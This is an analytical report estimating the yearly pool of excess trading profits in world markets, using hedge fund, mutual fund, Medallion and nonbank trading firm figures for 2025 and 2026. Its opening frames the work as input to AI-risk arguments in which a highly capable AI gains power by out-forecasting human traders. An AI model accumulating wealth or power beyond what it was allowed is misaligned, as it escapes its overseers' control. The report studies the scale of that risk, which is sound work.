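# The size of the total pool of trading profits in world markets

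## What counts as trading profit

Hedge funds, banks and specialist trading firms make money in financial markets by forecasting prices better than others, or by charging others for the chance to trade immediately. Some arguments about AI risk suppose that a very capable AI could grow powerful by out-forecasting all of them. To estimate how much such a system could win in a year, and whether that would be a large share of the world's wealth, we can start with what today's winners make. Honest figures for the same firm in the same year can differ tenfold, depending on what counts as trading profit.

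An investor can make money in two ways. The first is by holding shares in companies as they earn profits, pay dividends and grow, which makes all their shareholders richer without anyone having to lose. An investor can collect this gain without forecasting anything, by buying an index fund, which holds all the shares in a market in proportion to their value. The return on such a fund is the market return. The second way is through a transfer from another investor, as when someone buys a share just before its price jumps and gets the gain the seller would otherwise have had.

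Forecasting skill earns transfers, so the relevant figure is the excess gain, the part of a gain above what passive holdings of equal risk would have earned. Investors call this alpha when it is expressed as a percentage. The risk must be equal because a fund that borrows to hold twice as many shares will earn roughly double the market's rise in a good year, even if its managers predicted nothing.

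### Sharpe's arithmetic

In 1991 the economist William Sharpe gave a short proof that excess gains across a whole market sum to zero. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, quotes the argument before amending it. It goes like this:

1. Pick a market, such as all US-listed shares. Call an investor passive if they hold every share in the same proportions as the market does, and active if they hold anything else.
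2. Somebody owns every share. The market return is therefore the average of the passive return and the active return, weighted by the money in each group.
3. Passive investors earn the market return, because they hold the market.
4. If the whole averages 10% and the passive part earns 10%, the active part must average 10% as well.
5. Active investors pay more for research and trading, so after costs their average falls below the passive one.

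Suppose a market contains two equally risky companies, Alder and Birch, each worth $200 at the start of the year. Four investors have $100 each. Over the year Alder rises by 20% and Birch does not move, so the market rises from $400 to $440, a return of 10%.

| Investor | In Alder | In Birch | Value at year's end | Gain | Excess gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index holder | $50 | $50 | $110 | $10 | $0 |
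| Ana | $90 | $10 | $118 | $18 | +$8 |
| Ben | $40 | $60 | $108 | $8 | −$2 |
| Cara | $20 | $80 | $104 | $4 | −$6 |
| All four | $200 | $200 | $440 | $40 | $0 |

All four could truthfully report a profit, but $40 overstates how much there was to win by picking the right company. Ana won $8, which came from Ben and Cara, who held too little Alder. If Alder had instead stayed flat and Birch had fallen 20%, the index holder would have ended with $90 and Ana with $98. Ana would have reported a $2 loss, yet she would still have been $8 ahead of the index, and Ben and Cara would still have been $2 and $6 behind it. Reported gains overstate trading success when markets rise and understate it when they fall.

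Sharpe's zero is a net figure, so some traders can win, and it would still be zero if Ana had won $80. "Active" in Sharpe's sense also covers many participants who are not trying to beat anyone. Pedersen's examples include naive buyers of fashionable stocks, central banks that intervene in currency markets, and pension funds that hedge a mismatch between their assets and their promises. Professional traders can win from all of these year after year, and the net figure will remain zero. The pool is the yearly sum of excess gains made by winning traders worldwide. It measures the size of these transfers, which cannot be worked out from Sharpe's proof.

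### Where the arithmetic leaks

Pedersen's own objection is that passive investors have to trade. Sharpe's equality holds exactly if they start the period owning the whole market and never trade. But companies list new shares, issue more, buy some back, and move in and out of indexes, and an investor who wants to keep owning the market has to trade each time. Pedersen calculated that if an investor had bought every US-listed share in 1926 and then done nothing, that holding would have shrunk to about 60% of the market within ten years. Keeping up took yearly trading worth 7.6% of the portfolio on average between 1926 and 2015, though about 2.4 points of that came from mergers and similar events that may need no trade. For bonds, which mature and need replacing, the figure was around 20%.

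If passive holders buy at a premium and sell at a discount, active traders as a group can beat them before fees. The best-documented case is the initial public offering, in which a company first sells shares to the public. The offer price has typically been 10% to 20% below the price once trading began. New listings add about 1.2% to the US market each year, so a passive investor who buys only after trading begins gives up about 1.2% × 15%, or 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year. Pedersen put the cost of later share issues at another 6 basis points. He is a principal at AQR, an investment firm that sells active management, but he describes the advantage before fees only as "modest but nontrivial", and fees may well cancel it out.

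Some of his evidence is out of date. He cites a 2011 estimate that changes to the S&P 500 index cost investors tracking it 21 to 28 basis points a year. That estimate was based on newly added shares rising 8.8% before index funds could buy them. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) found that the abnormal return on joining the index fell from 7.4% in the 1990s to 0.3% over the past decade, even as the money tied to the index grew.

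The cost is still sizeable by a broader measure. Marco Sammon and John Shim estimated in a 2026 paper on index rebalancing that indexes lose 46 to 69 basis points a year by trading in response to share issues, buybacks and new listings, according to the abstract reprinted by the investment firm Alpha Architect. That is $4.6 billion to $6.9 billion on each trillion dollars of index holdings.

Not all of this should count as traders' winnings, because much of it probably goes to somebody else. *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?* (Sammon and Shim, 2024) found that when index funds are net buyers, the main sellers are the companies themselves. They supply nearly one share for every share the funds buy, apparently in large part by paying employees in stock. Most other institutions trade in the same direction as the index funds.

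Traders do profit from another predictable habit of large investors. Many institutions keep a fixed mix of shares and bonds, so they sell shares when a rise in price has pushed them above target. *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* estimates that this costs the institutions about $16 billion a year, and notes that some market participants trade ahead of the orders. That figure is again an upper limit on what traders collect from the institutions.

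So Sharpe's accounting leaves out some of the losers. Winning traders' excess gains come from other active investors, from index funds when they must trade, and from companies that sell their shares too cheaply. The accounting is simpler for futures and options, because each contract has two sides and, before costs, one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Who pays whom in a trade

*Trading and Electronic Markets* (Harris 2015) explains why anyone agrees to be on the losing side by sorting traders according to why they trade. Some want a profit. Others have different reasons: savers want to move money into the future, companies need foreign currency to pay a bill, farmers or airlines want to get rid of a risk, and gamblers want excitement. Economists often use the term "noise traders" for people who trade for reasons other than a better forecast. In Harris's account, everything the profit-seekers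 earn ultimately comes from what these traders are willing to pay to use the market, since the profit-seekers cannot all win from one another.

The label also fits many professionals who would reject it. Fund managers who regularly trail the market are using analysis that contains no information. They are right about as often as they are wrong, and they lose because trading costs money. Harris points out that if they were systematically wrong about shares, they could win by doing the opposite of what their analysis recommends. Even a well-read trader is in the same position when buying on good news that the price already reflects.

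Informed traders forecast the price better than the other side of the trade does. They usually trade with noise traders through a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy at one price (the bid) and sell at a slightly higher one (the ask). The gap between the two, the bid-ask spread, is the market maker's pay for being available whenever somebody wants to trade.

Suppose a share has a fair value of $21, and a market maker will buy it at $20 and sell it at $22. (Real spreads on large companies' shares are a tiny fraction of this.) In one morning, noise traders sell 500 shares to the market maker and buy 500 from it. They lose $1 a share against fair value, $1,000 in all. Then an informed trader, who has worked out before anyone else that the company is about to win a large contract, buys 100 shares at $22. The news comes out and the share price rises to $25.

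The informed trader made $300 by buying 100 shares from the market maker for $3 less than they turned out to be worth. The market maker lost that $300, which reduced its net gain for the morning to $700. The noise traders as a group lost $1,000. The news did not affect their total, because equal numbers of them had bought and sold before it, so the gains of those who bought offset the gains missed by those who sold. The pool in this small market is $1,000, of which the informed trader has $300 and the market maker $700.

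The noise traders paid for the informed trader's profit, although the informed trader never dealt with them. If the informed trader had bought 400 shares, the market maker would have lost $1,200 on them and finished the morning $200 down. A market maker that loses money overall has to widen its spread or quit. Harris describes a wider spread as a way to recover from all customers what the firm loses to the well-informed ones, whom it generally cannot identify in advance. The idea goes back at least to a 1971 article published under the name Bagehot. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes that article's argument that a market maker survives only if it gains more from people who need to trade than it loses to people with better information.

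When informed and uninformed traders deal directly, the mechanism is less visible but has the same effect. Just before a price rises, uninformed sellers easily sell to an informed buyer and miss the gain. Uninformed buyers that day would profit from the rise, but they must compete with the informed buyer for shares, so they either pay more or go without.

### Four profits from one year

Most published numbers on hedge funds and trading firms were compiled for clients, shareholders or journalists, and each audience wants a different figure. A hypothetical fund shows how much these figures can differ. It starts the year with $10 billion of clients' money and earns 16% after trading costs, while a passive portfolio of equal risk would have earned 9%. The managers charge 2% of the money they manage, or $200 million, plus 20% of the remaining $1.4 billion gain, or $280 million. These fees total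 $480 million, of which the managers spend $330 million on salaries, bonuses, data and rent.

| What somebody might call the year's profit | Arithmetic | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's reported gain before fees | 16% × $10 billion | $1,600 million |
| Clients' gain after fees | $1,600 million − $480 million | $1,120 million |
| Management company's profit | $480 million − $330 million | $150 million |
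| Excess gain before fees | $1,600 million − $900 million | $700 million |

The pool should include the $700 million. Of the other three figures, two are too high and one is far too low. No fixed ratio would convert them, because the market return changes every year.

**Reported or excess gain.** Only the excess gain came from other traders. Anyone holding an index fund could have earned the remaining $900 million, including an AI with no forecasting ability. This correction matters most for hedge funds and other investment managers. It matters much less for a market maker that holds shares for seconds and ends the day owning almost nothing, because a market rise of 10% a year adds very little over a few seconds.

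**Before or after fees.** The pool includes gains before fees are deducted, because a fee only divides the gains between the manager and the client. Pedersen cites a 2016 study in which institutional asset managers beat their benchmarks by 86 basis points before fees and 42 after, so fees took roughly half of the advantage. In the invented fund, the clients keep $220 million of the $700 million.

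**Revenue or profit.** The same reasoning applies to firms that trade with their own money, so net trading revenue is a better measure than profit of how much there is to take. Net trading revenue is a firm's trading gains minus its trading losses and the direct costs of trading, before pay and overheads. If a firm pays half of this to its staff, it reports a much smaller profit, but its counterparties still lost the full amount. An AI that displaced the firm might need fewer staff and more computers, and nobody can say in advance what its costs would be.

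This report measures the pool of trading profits as a yearly flow, with 2025 as the base year. Rankings of the most successful funds often give each fund's total gains since its launch, which may cover twenty or thirty years, so these totals can't be compared directly with another firm's revenue for a single year. Comparing the pool with a stock such as world wealth requires an explicit assumption about how many years of profits accumulate.

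Trading profits also include gains from luck. In any year about half of all active investors will finish ahead of the others by chance, and adding up every winner's excess gain would produce an enormous sum that mostly changes hands again the next year. Where the data allow, it is better to take whole classes of professional traders and subtract the losers' losses from the winners' gains. The net result is closer to a reward for skill, speed or the service of being ready to trade. It still includes some luck, since a whole class of funds can have a good year.

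## Counting the gains of hedge funds and other active managers

Hedge funds are private investment funds, open mainly to institutions and rich individuals, that can borrow, bet on falling prices and trade in almost any market. The most widely quoted estimates of their gains come from LCH Investments, a company in the Edmond de Rothschild group that spent decades picking hedge funds for clients. LCH put the industry's gains for 2025 at a record $543.0 billion after fees. Its top 20 managers, ranked by the money they have made since they started, earned $115.8 billion of that, according to the release reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025*.

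Hedge fund gains vary so much from year to year that a single year is a poor guide. The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from earlier LCH releases, which appear in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Great Money Managers* and *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn Close To $100 Billion In Profits*. Fortune (2023) reported LCH's estimates for 2022.

| Year | All hedge funds, after fees | Top 20 managers, after fees | LCH's running total since 1969 |
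|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −$208 billion | +$22.4 billion | – |
| 2023 | +$218.0 billion | +$67.0 billion | $1,638 billion |
| 2024 | +$289 billion | +$93.7 billion | $1,927 billion |
| 2025 | +$543.0 billion | +$115.8 billion | $2,367 billion |

The four years average about $210 billion, so the gain in 2025 was roughly two and a half times the average. Euronews (2023), using the same source, reported that the 2022 loss was the largest since 2008, when hedge funds lost $565 billion. The 2022 loss doesn't necessarily mean that hedge funds traded badly, because the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by about 20% that year. Funds outside the top 20 lost 8.2%, about as much as someone would have lost with 40% of their money in the index and the rest in cash.

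LCH compiles its figures from meetings with fund managers, audited and internal reports, confidential sources and its own estimates. It counts what managers make on their own money inside their funds. It also counts the gains of "long only" portfolios, which just own shares, if the manager picks the shares rather than following an index. Including these portfolios adds a lot of market return to the totals.

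### Testing the LCH figures

Rick Sopher, who chaired LCH until 2025, said in the release that the top 20 generated 41.0% of all hedge fund gains in 2025, and Institutional Investor repeated this. But the top 20 gained $115.8 billion, which is 21% of the $543.0 billion gained by all hedge funds. The 41% is the top 20's share of gains since 1969 ($969.8 billion out of $2,367 billion), which Sopher seems to have attached to the wrong period. The top 20 managed $739.8 billion at the start of 2025, so a gain of $115.8 billion is a return of 15.7%, which matches the return LCH states for them. A 41% share of the year's gains would have required a return of about 30%.

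The error matters for judging how concentrated trading skill is. The top 20 held 16.6% of the industry's assets at the end of 2025. If they had made 41% of the gains, they would have earned about 2.5 times the industry average per dollar. With their actual share of 21%, they earned about 1.3 times the average. Even that slightly overstates their advantage, because LCH picks the list at the end of the year, when it already knows who did well.

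LCH's running total has a larger discrepancy in 2025. Adding 2024's $289 billion gain to the $1,638 billion total at the end of 2023 gives the $1,927 billion that LCH published a year later. Adding 2025's $543 billion should then give $2,470 billion, but LCH published $2,367 billion, $103 billion less. The top 20's lifetime total matches its yearly gains to within about half a billion dollars, so the gap lies in LCH's estimates for the other managers. LCH may have revised earlier years downward or changed which funds it covers.

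Another data company's figures suggest that the $543 billion is about right for 2025 and the revision affected earlier years. HFR, which collects results from thousands of funds, estimated performance gains of $527.0 billion in HFR's *Global Hedge Fund Industry Capital Surges Past Historic $5 Trillion Milestone* (2026). This is weaker support than it looks, since LCH lists HFR among its sources for assets and flows. HFR also reported that the industry's capital grew by $642.8 billion, a number that would be wrong to use as profit because $115.8 billion of it was new money from investors. (That this matches the top 20's gains to the last digit is a coincidence.)

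### From reported gains to excess gains

The $543 billion is a reported gain after fees. To measure the pool, we need excess gains before fees, so we add the fees back and subtract what the same capital would have earned without skill.

If the whole hedge fund industry earned the 12.6% that HFR (2026) reported for its main index in 2025, gains of $543 billion imply capital of $543 billion ÷ 0.126, or about $4.3 trillion. However, the index weights all funds equally, regardless of size, so its return may differ from the return on the industry's total capital. Other estimates are similar. HFR's capital figures rise from about $4.5 trillion at the start of 2025 to $5.15 trillion at the end. With Intelligence's *Top 20 Hedge Funds H1 2025* estimated that firms with more than $1 billion had $3.6 trillion in mid-2025, about 86% of the industry's capital, which implies a total of $4.2 trillion.

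**Fees.** LCH estimated that fees took $1,795 billion, or 48.2%, of the $3,722 billion that hedge funds made between 1969 and 2024. That share is too high to use for 2025. It would make the year's gains before fees about double the $543 billion and put fees at around $500 billion, nearly 12% of all the capital. Hedge funds typically charge 1.5% to 2% of assets and about a fifth of profits.

The long-run share is so high because investors pay fees on gains that later disappear. Suppose an investor holds two funds, and one gains $100 million while the other loses $100 million. With a 20% performance fee, the investor pays $20 million on a combined profit of zero. The losing fund normally has to win back its losses before charging a performance fee again, but the investor loses that benefit if the fund closes or the investor leaves.

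*The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) estimates fees and gains before fees for nearly 6,000 funds between 1995 and 2016, including funds that had since shut down. The contracts set an average performance fee of 19.0%, but investors paid $113.3 billion on cumulative profits of $228.2 billion, or 49.6%. Investors could not offset gains at some funds with losses at others, which raised the rate to 34.5%. Most of the remaining increase came from investors withdrawing and funds closing after losses. In 2008 the funds in the sample lost $147.1 billion before fees, but their investors still paid $4.4 billion in performance fees.

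What funds charge in a good year is a better guide to 2025's fees. A management fee of 1.5% on $4.3 trillion is $65 billion. If performance fees took 19% of the profits left after that, and investors kept $543 billion, performance fees were about $127 billion, for a total of about $190 billion. Ben-David and his co-authors found that fees averaged 3.44% of assets a year, which would give $150 billion, but that is probably too low for 2025, since performance fees rise with profits. A 2% management fee and a 20% performance fee would give about $220 billion. Even that may be too low, because the large multi-manager firms, which spread their capital among many internal trading teams, also bill investors directly for running costs such as traders' pay.

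**The return on cash.** Three-month US Treasury bills, about the safest investment available, returned 4.18% in 2025, according to UBS. The funds could have earned about $180 billion by holding their $4.3 trillion in these bills.

The MSCI World index of shares in developed countries returned 21.09%, which was 16.91 percentage points more than Treasury bills. A fund that tends to rise by 4% when shares rise by 10% has a market exposure of 40%. Anyone could have earned 40% of those 16.91 points by taking the same exposure. Nobody knows the industry's true exposure, but 40% fits the losses of 2022. The table also includes estimates for 30% and 50%.

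| 2025, in billions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains after fees | 543 | 543 | 543 |
| Add fees | +150 | +190 | +220 |
| Subtract return on Treasury bills | −180 | −180 | −180 |
| Assumed market exposure | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Subtract extra return from that exposure | −364 | −292 | −219 |
| **Excess gains before fees** | **149** | **261** | **364** |

The estimates range from about $150 billion to $360 billion, and most of that range comes from the exposure assumed. Each additional ten percentage points of exposure lowers the result by $73 billion, more than the difference between the low and high fee estimates. Using HFR's average capital for the year, about $4.8 trillion, would lower the middle estimate by roughly $50 billion. If the true gain in 2025 was $440 billion, the amount by which LCH's running total rose, all three estimates would fall by $100 billion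 or more.

Many hedge funds also own the bonds of riskier companies, and a global index of those bonds returned 12.06%. If the industry had a further 20% exposure to such bonds, another $68 billion of its gains would be market return. This arithmetic alone makes the high column look less likely to me than the low one.

Goldman Sachs takes a more favorable view of hedge funds. It lends to them and handles their trades, so it has good data on them and an interest in their success. Its *Hedge Funds Have Momentum After Posting Double-Digit Returns Last Year* (2026) reports that alpha's share of hedge fund returns was the highest in more than 30 years, and that the funds' exposure to markets had fallen. It also reports that hedge funds returned an average of 11.8% in 2025, beating a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. But using UBS's figures for world shares and US bonds, that portfolio returned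 15.6%. Goldman must have used different indexes or a different comparison, which shows how much the choice of benchmark matters.

### The record that was mostly market return

TCI Fund Management, a London firm run by Chris Hohn, made $18.9 billion for its investors in 2025, the largest gain by any manager in a single year. Its main fund returned 27.8%. Institutional Investor describes the fund as "essentially a concentrated long-only portfolio" of mostly European and American shares.

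A gain of $18.9 billion on a 27.8% return implies capital of about $68 billion. The same money in the MSCI World index would have made $14.3 billion, about three quarters as much, so the excess gain after fees was about $4.6 billion. That is still a large excess for one year, and it could reflect skilled stock picking or luck.

Citadel, Ken Griffin's multi-manager firm, earned $7.4 billion for investors in 2025, well under half of TCI's gain, and its flagship fund returned 10.2%, as Kumar (2026) reported in *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025*. Multi-manager firms try to balance bets on rising prices with bets on falling ones. If Citadel had no net exposure to the market, we need to subtract only the return on Treasury bills, about $3.0 billion. That leaves $4.4 billion, almost the same as the amount left for TCI. Before fees and costs, Citadel may well have been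 ahead, since multi-manager firms pass so many of their expenses on to investors.

### Funds that the databases miss

Hedge funds report to companies like HFR voluntarily, usually to attract investors, so a fund that is already full has little reason to report. *The Hedge Fund Industry is Bigger (and has Performed Better)* (Barth, Joenvaara and colleagues, 2020) found that the published record makes hedge funds' performance look worse than it was. Academics had long assumed that the record was too flattering, because failing funds would not report.

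"The Hedge Fund Industry Is Bigger (and Has Performed Better) Than You Think" merged seven commercial databases and matched the funds by name to filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which allowed it to use confidential regulatory data from 2013 to 2016 on large funds missing from the databases. It estimated that the industry had at least $5.0 trillion of investors' capital in 2016, while commercial estimates ranged from $2.3 trillion to $3.7 trillion. Over the sample period, the funds missing from the databases returned 29% in total, compared with 10% for the funds in them.

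Greater risk did not explain the difference. The average unlisted fund had an alpha, or return beyond what its exposure to the market and several other common sources of return would explain, of 0.470% a month before fees, which is more than 5% a year. The average listed fund had an alpha of −0.146% a month, so the listed funds as a group showed no skill. A later version of the study, summarised by Alpha Architect, again concluded that research using only the commercial databases had made hedge funds look worse than they were.

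If LCH misses a similar share of the industry today, capital and excess gains could both be about a third higher than the table shows, which would put the middle estimate near $360 billion and the high estimate near $500 billion. I doubt the full correction applies, because LCH has its own contacts at the largest managers and so probably captures many funds that don't report to databases. The gap in coverage may also have changed since 2016.

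The study also allows a rough estimate for an ordinary year. About half of the $5.0 trillion was in unlisted funds. Applying the two average alphas to the two halves gives a gain of $141 billion and a loss of $44 billion, or a net excess gain of nearly $100 billion a year before fees. This calculation assumes that large and small funds are equally skilled, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

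Ben-David and his co-authors' figures support the same conclusion. If fees were 3.44% of assets a year and took 63.6% of all returns above the risk-free rate, those returns averaged 5.4% of assets before fees. If shares beat Treasury bills by 6 percentage points a year over the period and the funds' exposure to shares was 40%, then 2.4 points were market return and about 3 points were excess. The same excess return on today's $4.3 trillion would be about $130 billion a year.

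Both estimates are well below the $261 billion in the middle column for 2025. Either hedge funds had an unusually good year, as Goldman's analysts believe, or they took more risk than a 40% exposure to shares involves. I would use a range of $150 billion to $360 billion for 2025 and expect about $100 billion to $150 billion in a typical year.

### Why average returns mislead

Hedge funds tend to earn their highest percentage returns while they are small, so the common shortcut of multiplying their average return over many years by the industry's capital today overstates the dollars they earned.

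Suppose a fund starts with $100 million and gains 50% in its first year. Impressed investors then add enough money to bring it to $1 billion, and it loses 20% in its second year. An investor who stayed for both years earned about 9.5% a year. But the fund made $50 million in the first year and lost $200 million in the second, so investors as a group lost $150 million.

Dichev and Yu (2011), in *Higher risk, lower returns*, measured this effect across the industry. They treated investors' deposits and withdrawals as cash flows and calculated the single rate of return that would account for them, which gives more weight to periods when more money was invested. These returns were 3 to 7 percentage points a year lower than the funds' published returns. After adjusting for risk, investors' alpha was close to zero.

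That result covers only what investors kept after fees. Hedge funds could still have won large sums from other traders, with managers taking most of the winnings. The problem affects any estimate of the pool based on percentage returns, but not LCH's figures, which are already in dollars.

### Mutual funds and other conventional managers

Hedge funds are a small part of professional investing. Far more people own mutual funds, which are open to the public and mostly just hold shares or bonds. Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, argued that economists had been measuring these managers' skill wrongly by looking at percentages. Their alternative, which they call value added, is almost exactly what the pool requires:

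value added = (return before fees − benchmark return) × assets managed

Peter Lynch's record at Fidelity's Magellan fund shows how a manager's dollar gains can grow while his percentage margin over the benchmark shrinks. In his first five years running the fund, Lynch beat the benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five, he beat it by only 0.2% a month, on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. His skill had faded if judged by the percentage margin, the usual measure, but the amount he won had risen from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

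The two economists compared each fund's returns with those of the Vanguard index funds that investors could have bought at the time. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year. Roughly half of that came from diversification, the convenience to clients of holding many assets through one fund, and wasn't won from other traders. The distribution was also lopsided. CXO Advisory gives the mean as $270,000 a month and the median as −$20,000, in year-2000 dollars. The typical mutual fund therefore lost a small amount on net, and a minority of large, skilled funds made up for the rest.

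The Investment Adviser Association's *Measuring Active Managers’ Value Added* (2019) covered more than 6,000 funds over more than 30 years. Their combined value added would have been $19 billion a year if they had all operated at once. They did not, and half of the value came from diversification, so the funds probably won less than $10 billion a year by picking investments. Prices have risen since 2000 and the funds have grown, but mutual funds' gains still look small beside those of hedge funds.

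I am much less sure about money managed for pension funds and other institutions. The 2016 study that Pedersen cites found that institutional managers beat their benchmarks by 0.86% a year before fees. If they actively managed $10 trillion, a figure used only for illustration, that would be $86 billion a year, several times the mutual fund figure. But a slightly harder benchmark could erase most of the advantage. A range of $10 billion to $90 billion for all conventional managers is about as precise as this evidence allows.

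### Medallion

The best-documented case of large profits from trading skill alone is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician and former code-breaker Jim Simons. The fund uses computers to look for patterns in prices. Gregory Zuckerman published its record in his 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. The publisher's summary of the book puts the fund's trading gains since 1988 at more than $100 billion.

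The finance professor Bradford Cornell analysed the returns of Renaissance's Medallion fund from 1988 to 2018. They averaged 66.1% a year before fees and 39.2% after, as CXO Advisory reports, and the fund never had a losing year before fees. Fortune (2024) put the average after fees at almost 40% through 2023. Medallion's exposure to the market was negative, according to the summary of Cornell's paper in 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, so subtracting a market return would not reduce its gains. Luck is a poor explanation for 31 winning years in a row. The main reservation is that Cornell had to rely on the figures in Zuckerman's book because Renaissance is secretive.

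Medallion's profits in dollars are surprisingly modest given such returns. The fund made $100 billion over 31 years, or about $3.2 billion a year, though profits were presumably much larger in the later years than in the early ones. Cornell calculated that $100 invested in 1988 and compounded at the fund's returns before fees would have become $398.7 million by 2018. At the same rate, $10 million would have become about $40 trillion, or nine times the capital of today's hedge fund industry.

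Medallion's profits didn't stay in the fund to compound. The fund is open only to Renaissance's employees, and it appears to pay out large sums every year to keep its size roughly constant. This is probably because its managers think they could not invest much more without lowering the returns, since larger orders push prices further against the trader who places them. So a return of 66% on a fund of limited size is evidence of extraordinary skill, but multiplying that return by a larger amount of capital wouldn't show what a better trader would earn.

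Medallion also shows that the hedge fund totals can leave out some trading profits. LCH typically stops counting a manager's gains once the manager formally stops running money for outsiders, so its figures can miss the profits of people who trade only for themselves, such as the staff and owners of Jane Street and similar firms.

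## Counting the revenue of trading firms, banks and commodity houses

Nonbank trading firms, such as Jane Street, are the largest group of traders that hedge fund totals leave out. They make markets and trade mainly with their own money, and most publish no accounts. The usual estimate of their combined earnings comes from Crisil Coalition Greenwich, a research company that tracks the revenue of banks and their rivals. The TRADE's *NBLPs knock on the door, banks still own the house* reported the company's total for 2025 as $114.4 billion. (NBLP stands for nonbank liquidity provider, the company's term for these firms.) Coalition Greenwich (2026) put the rise since 2024 at 45%, which implies a 2024 total of about $79 billion.

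Coalition Greenwich's interview *Market-making and wider product reach power NBLP growth* describes the 2025 total as a record of more than $110 billion. This is a looser wording of the same estimate, and $114.4 billion is the more precise figure to use.

Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, splits the 2025 total into market making and everything else these firms do with their own capital. For 2024, Coalition Greenwich's *Understanding nonbank liquidity provider market-making revenue* gives only the market-making figure, and subtracting it from that year's total gives the other.

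| Nonbank trading firms, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | 25.6 | 30.2 | 4.6 |
| Proprietary trading and investment | about 53 | 84.3 | about 31 |
| Total | about 79 | 114.4 | about 36 |

Market making supplied only about an eighth of the growth. Raman Kalra, who runs this research at Coalition Greenwich, told The TRADE that "valuation uplifts on direct investments" contributed to the rest. These uplifts were increases in the value of stakes that some firms owned in private companies.

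The $84.3 billion combines several kinds of proprietary trading and investment, and not all of it came from betting that prices would rise. Suppose a share in an index fund trades at $100.00 while the shares inside the fund cost $99.97. A firm that buys the shares and sells the fund makes three cents, whatever the market does next. This counts as proprietary trading because the firm used its own capital and accepted prices that others were offering. The category also includes positions held for months and stakes in startups.

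Coalition Greenwich compiles the figures from financial disclosures, investor presentations and media articles, then checks them with people in the industry, according to the methodology in its paper *The expanding role of NBLPs*. Many of those disclosures exist only because the firms borrow money and have to show lenders their results, which then reach the press. So comparing the total with press reports on single firms can reveal an inconsistency but can't independently confirm the total.

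### The largest firms

Jane Street made $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, Hudson River Trading about $12.3 billion and Citadel Securities about $12.2 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record $40bn trading haul*, which cites Reuters. Citadel Securities is a market maker and a separate business from the hedge fund firm Citadel, though Ken Griffin founded both. Together the three firms made $64.1 billion, or 56% of Coalition Greenwich's total, and Jane Street alone made 35%.

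That leaves about $50 billion for everyone else, including large private firms such as Susquehanna. This is about fourteen times the 2025 revenue of Virtu Financial, one of the few firms that publish full accounts, which was $3.63 billion. The $50 billion is plausible for a worldwide industry, but it is the least certain part of the total.

Jane Street's revenue almost quadrupled in two years, from $10.6 billion in 2023 to $39.6 billion in 2025. The 2023 figure is from The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024), which cites documents shown to investors. The firm made $17.3 billion in the first half of 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) gives $15.5 billion for the final quarter, which leaves $6.8 billion for the third. Estimating the year's revenue by multiplying one quarter by four would therefore have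 given anything from $27 billion to $62 billion, depending on the quarter.

Jane Street made $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about one and a half times its revenue for all of 2023.

Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month since 2016. It had still made more than $40 billion for the year by 14 August, according to the Financial Times figures in PPC Land's *Jane Street loses $15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July* (2026).

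These numbers imply an enormous second quarter. Jane Street told its staff that revenue for the year had fallen about 25% from its late-June peak, according to Hedgeweek's *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures*. If $15 billion was a quarter of the peak, the peak was about $60 billion:

- $15 billion ÷ 0.25 = $60 billion by late June
- $60 billion − $16.1 billion in the first quarter = about $44 billion in the second

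A different calculation gives a slightly lower figure for the second quarter. International Business Times UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026) gives the $40 billion as the total through the end of July. Adding back the July loss and subtracting the first quarter leaves at least $39 billion. If the $40 billion instead runs to mid-August, some of it may have come from August trading. Either way, Jane Street seems to have made about as much in three months as in all of 2025.

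Revenue of $40 billion would be about four times the $10.1 billion Jane Street made in the second quarter of 2025, but its rivals' results make this easier to believe. Hudson River's revenue also more than quadrupled, to $11.4 billion (Hedgeweek, *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*), and Citadel Securities' more than tripled, to $7.3 billion (Hedgeweek, *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*). Together, the three firms made roughly $60 billion in one quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Unless the rest of the year goes very badly, the 2026 pool will be much larger than the 2025 one. Coalition Greenwich leaves open whether such returns are a new normal or the product of an unusual moment.

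### How a bet on AI became trading revenue

Net trading revenue includes changes in the value of anything a firm still owns. These changes can have a large effect on revenue, as they did with Jane Street's investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet heavily on AI-related companies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the fund in 2024. He told investors that it had returned 439% in the first half of 2026. PPC Land reported that the fund had borrowed enough to hold positions worth about four times its capital. When AI shares fell in July, its banks demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell its publicly traded shares to Citadel at a steep discount. It lost about 67% that month.

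Jane Street's $2.5 billion investment in the fund had grown to $10 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in eFinancialCareers' *What a Jane Street partner said about losing $15bn in July alone*. A 67% fall would cut that by $6.7 billion, which fits the Journal's estimate of a loss of up to $7 billion. Jane Street said the stake ended up roughly flat for the year. So the fund probably added several billion dollars to Jane Street's revenue in the first half and took away a similar amount in July. A revenue estimate based on the second quarter alone would include gains that were lost in July.

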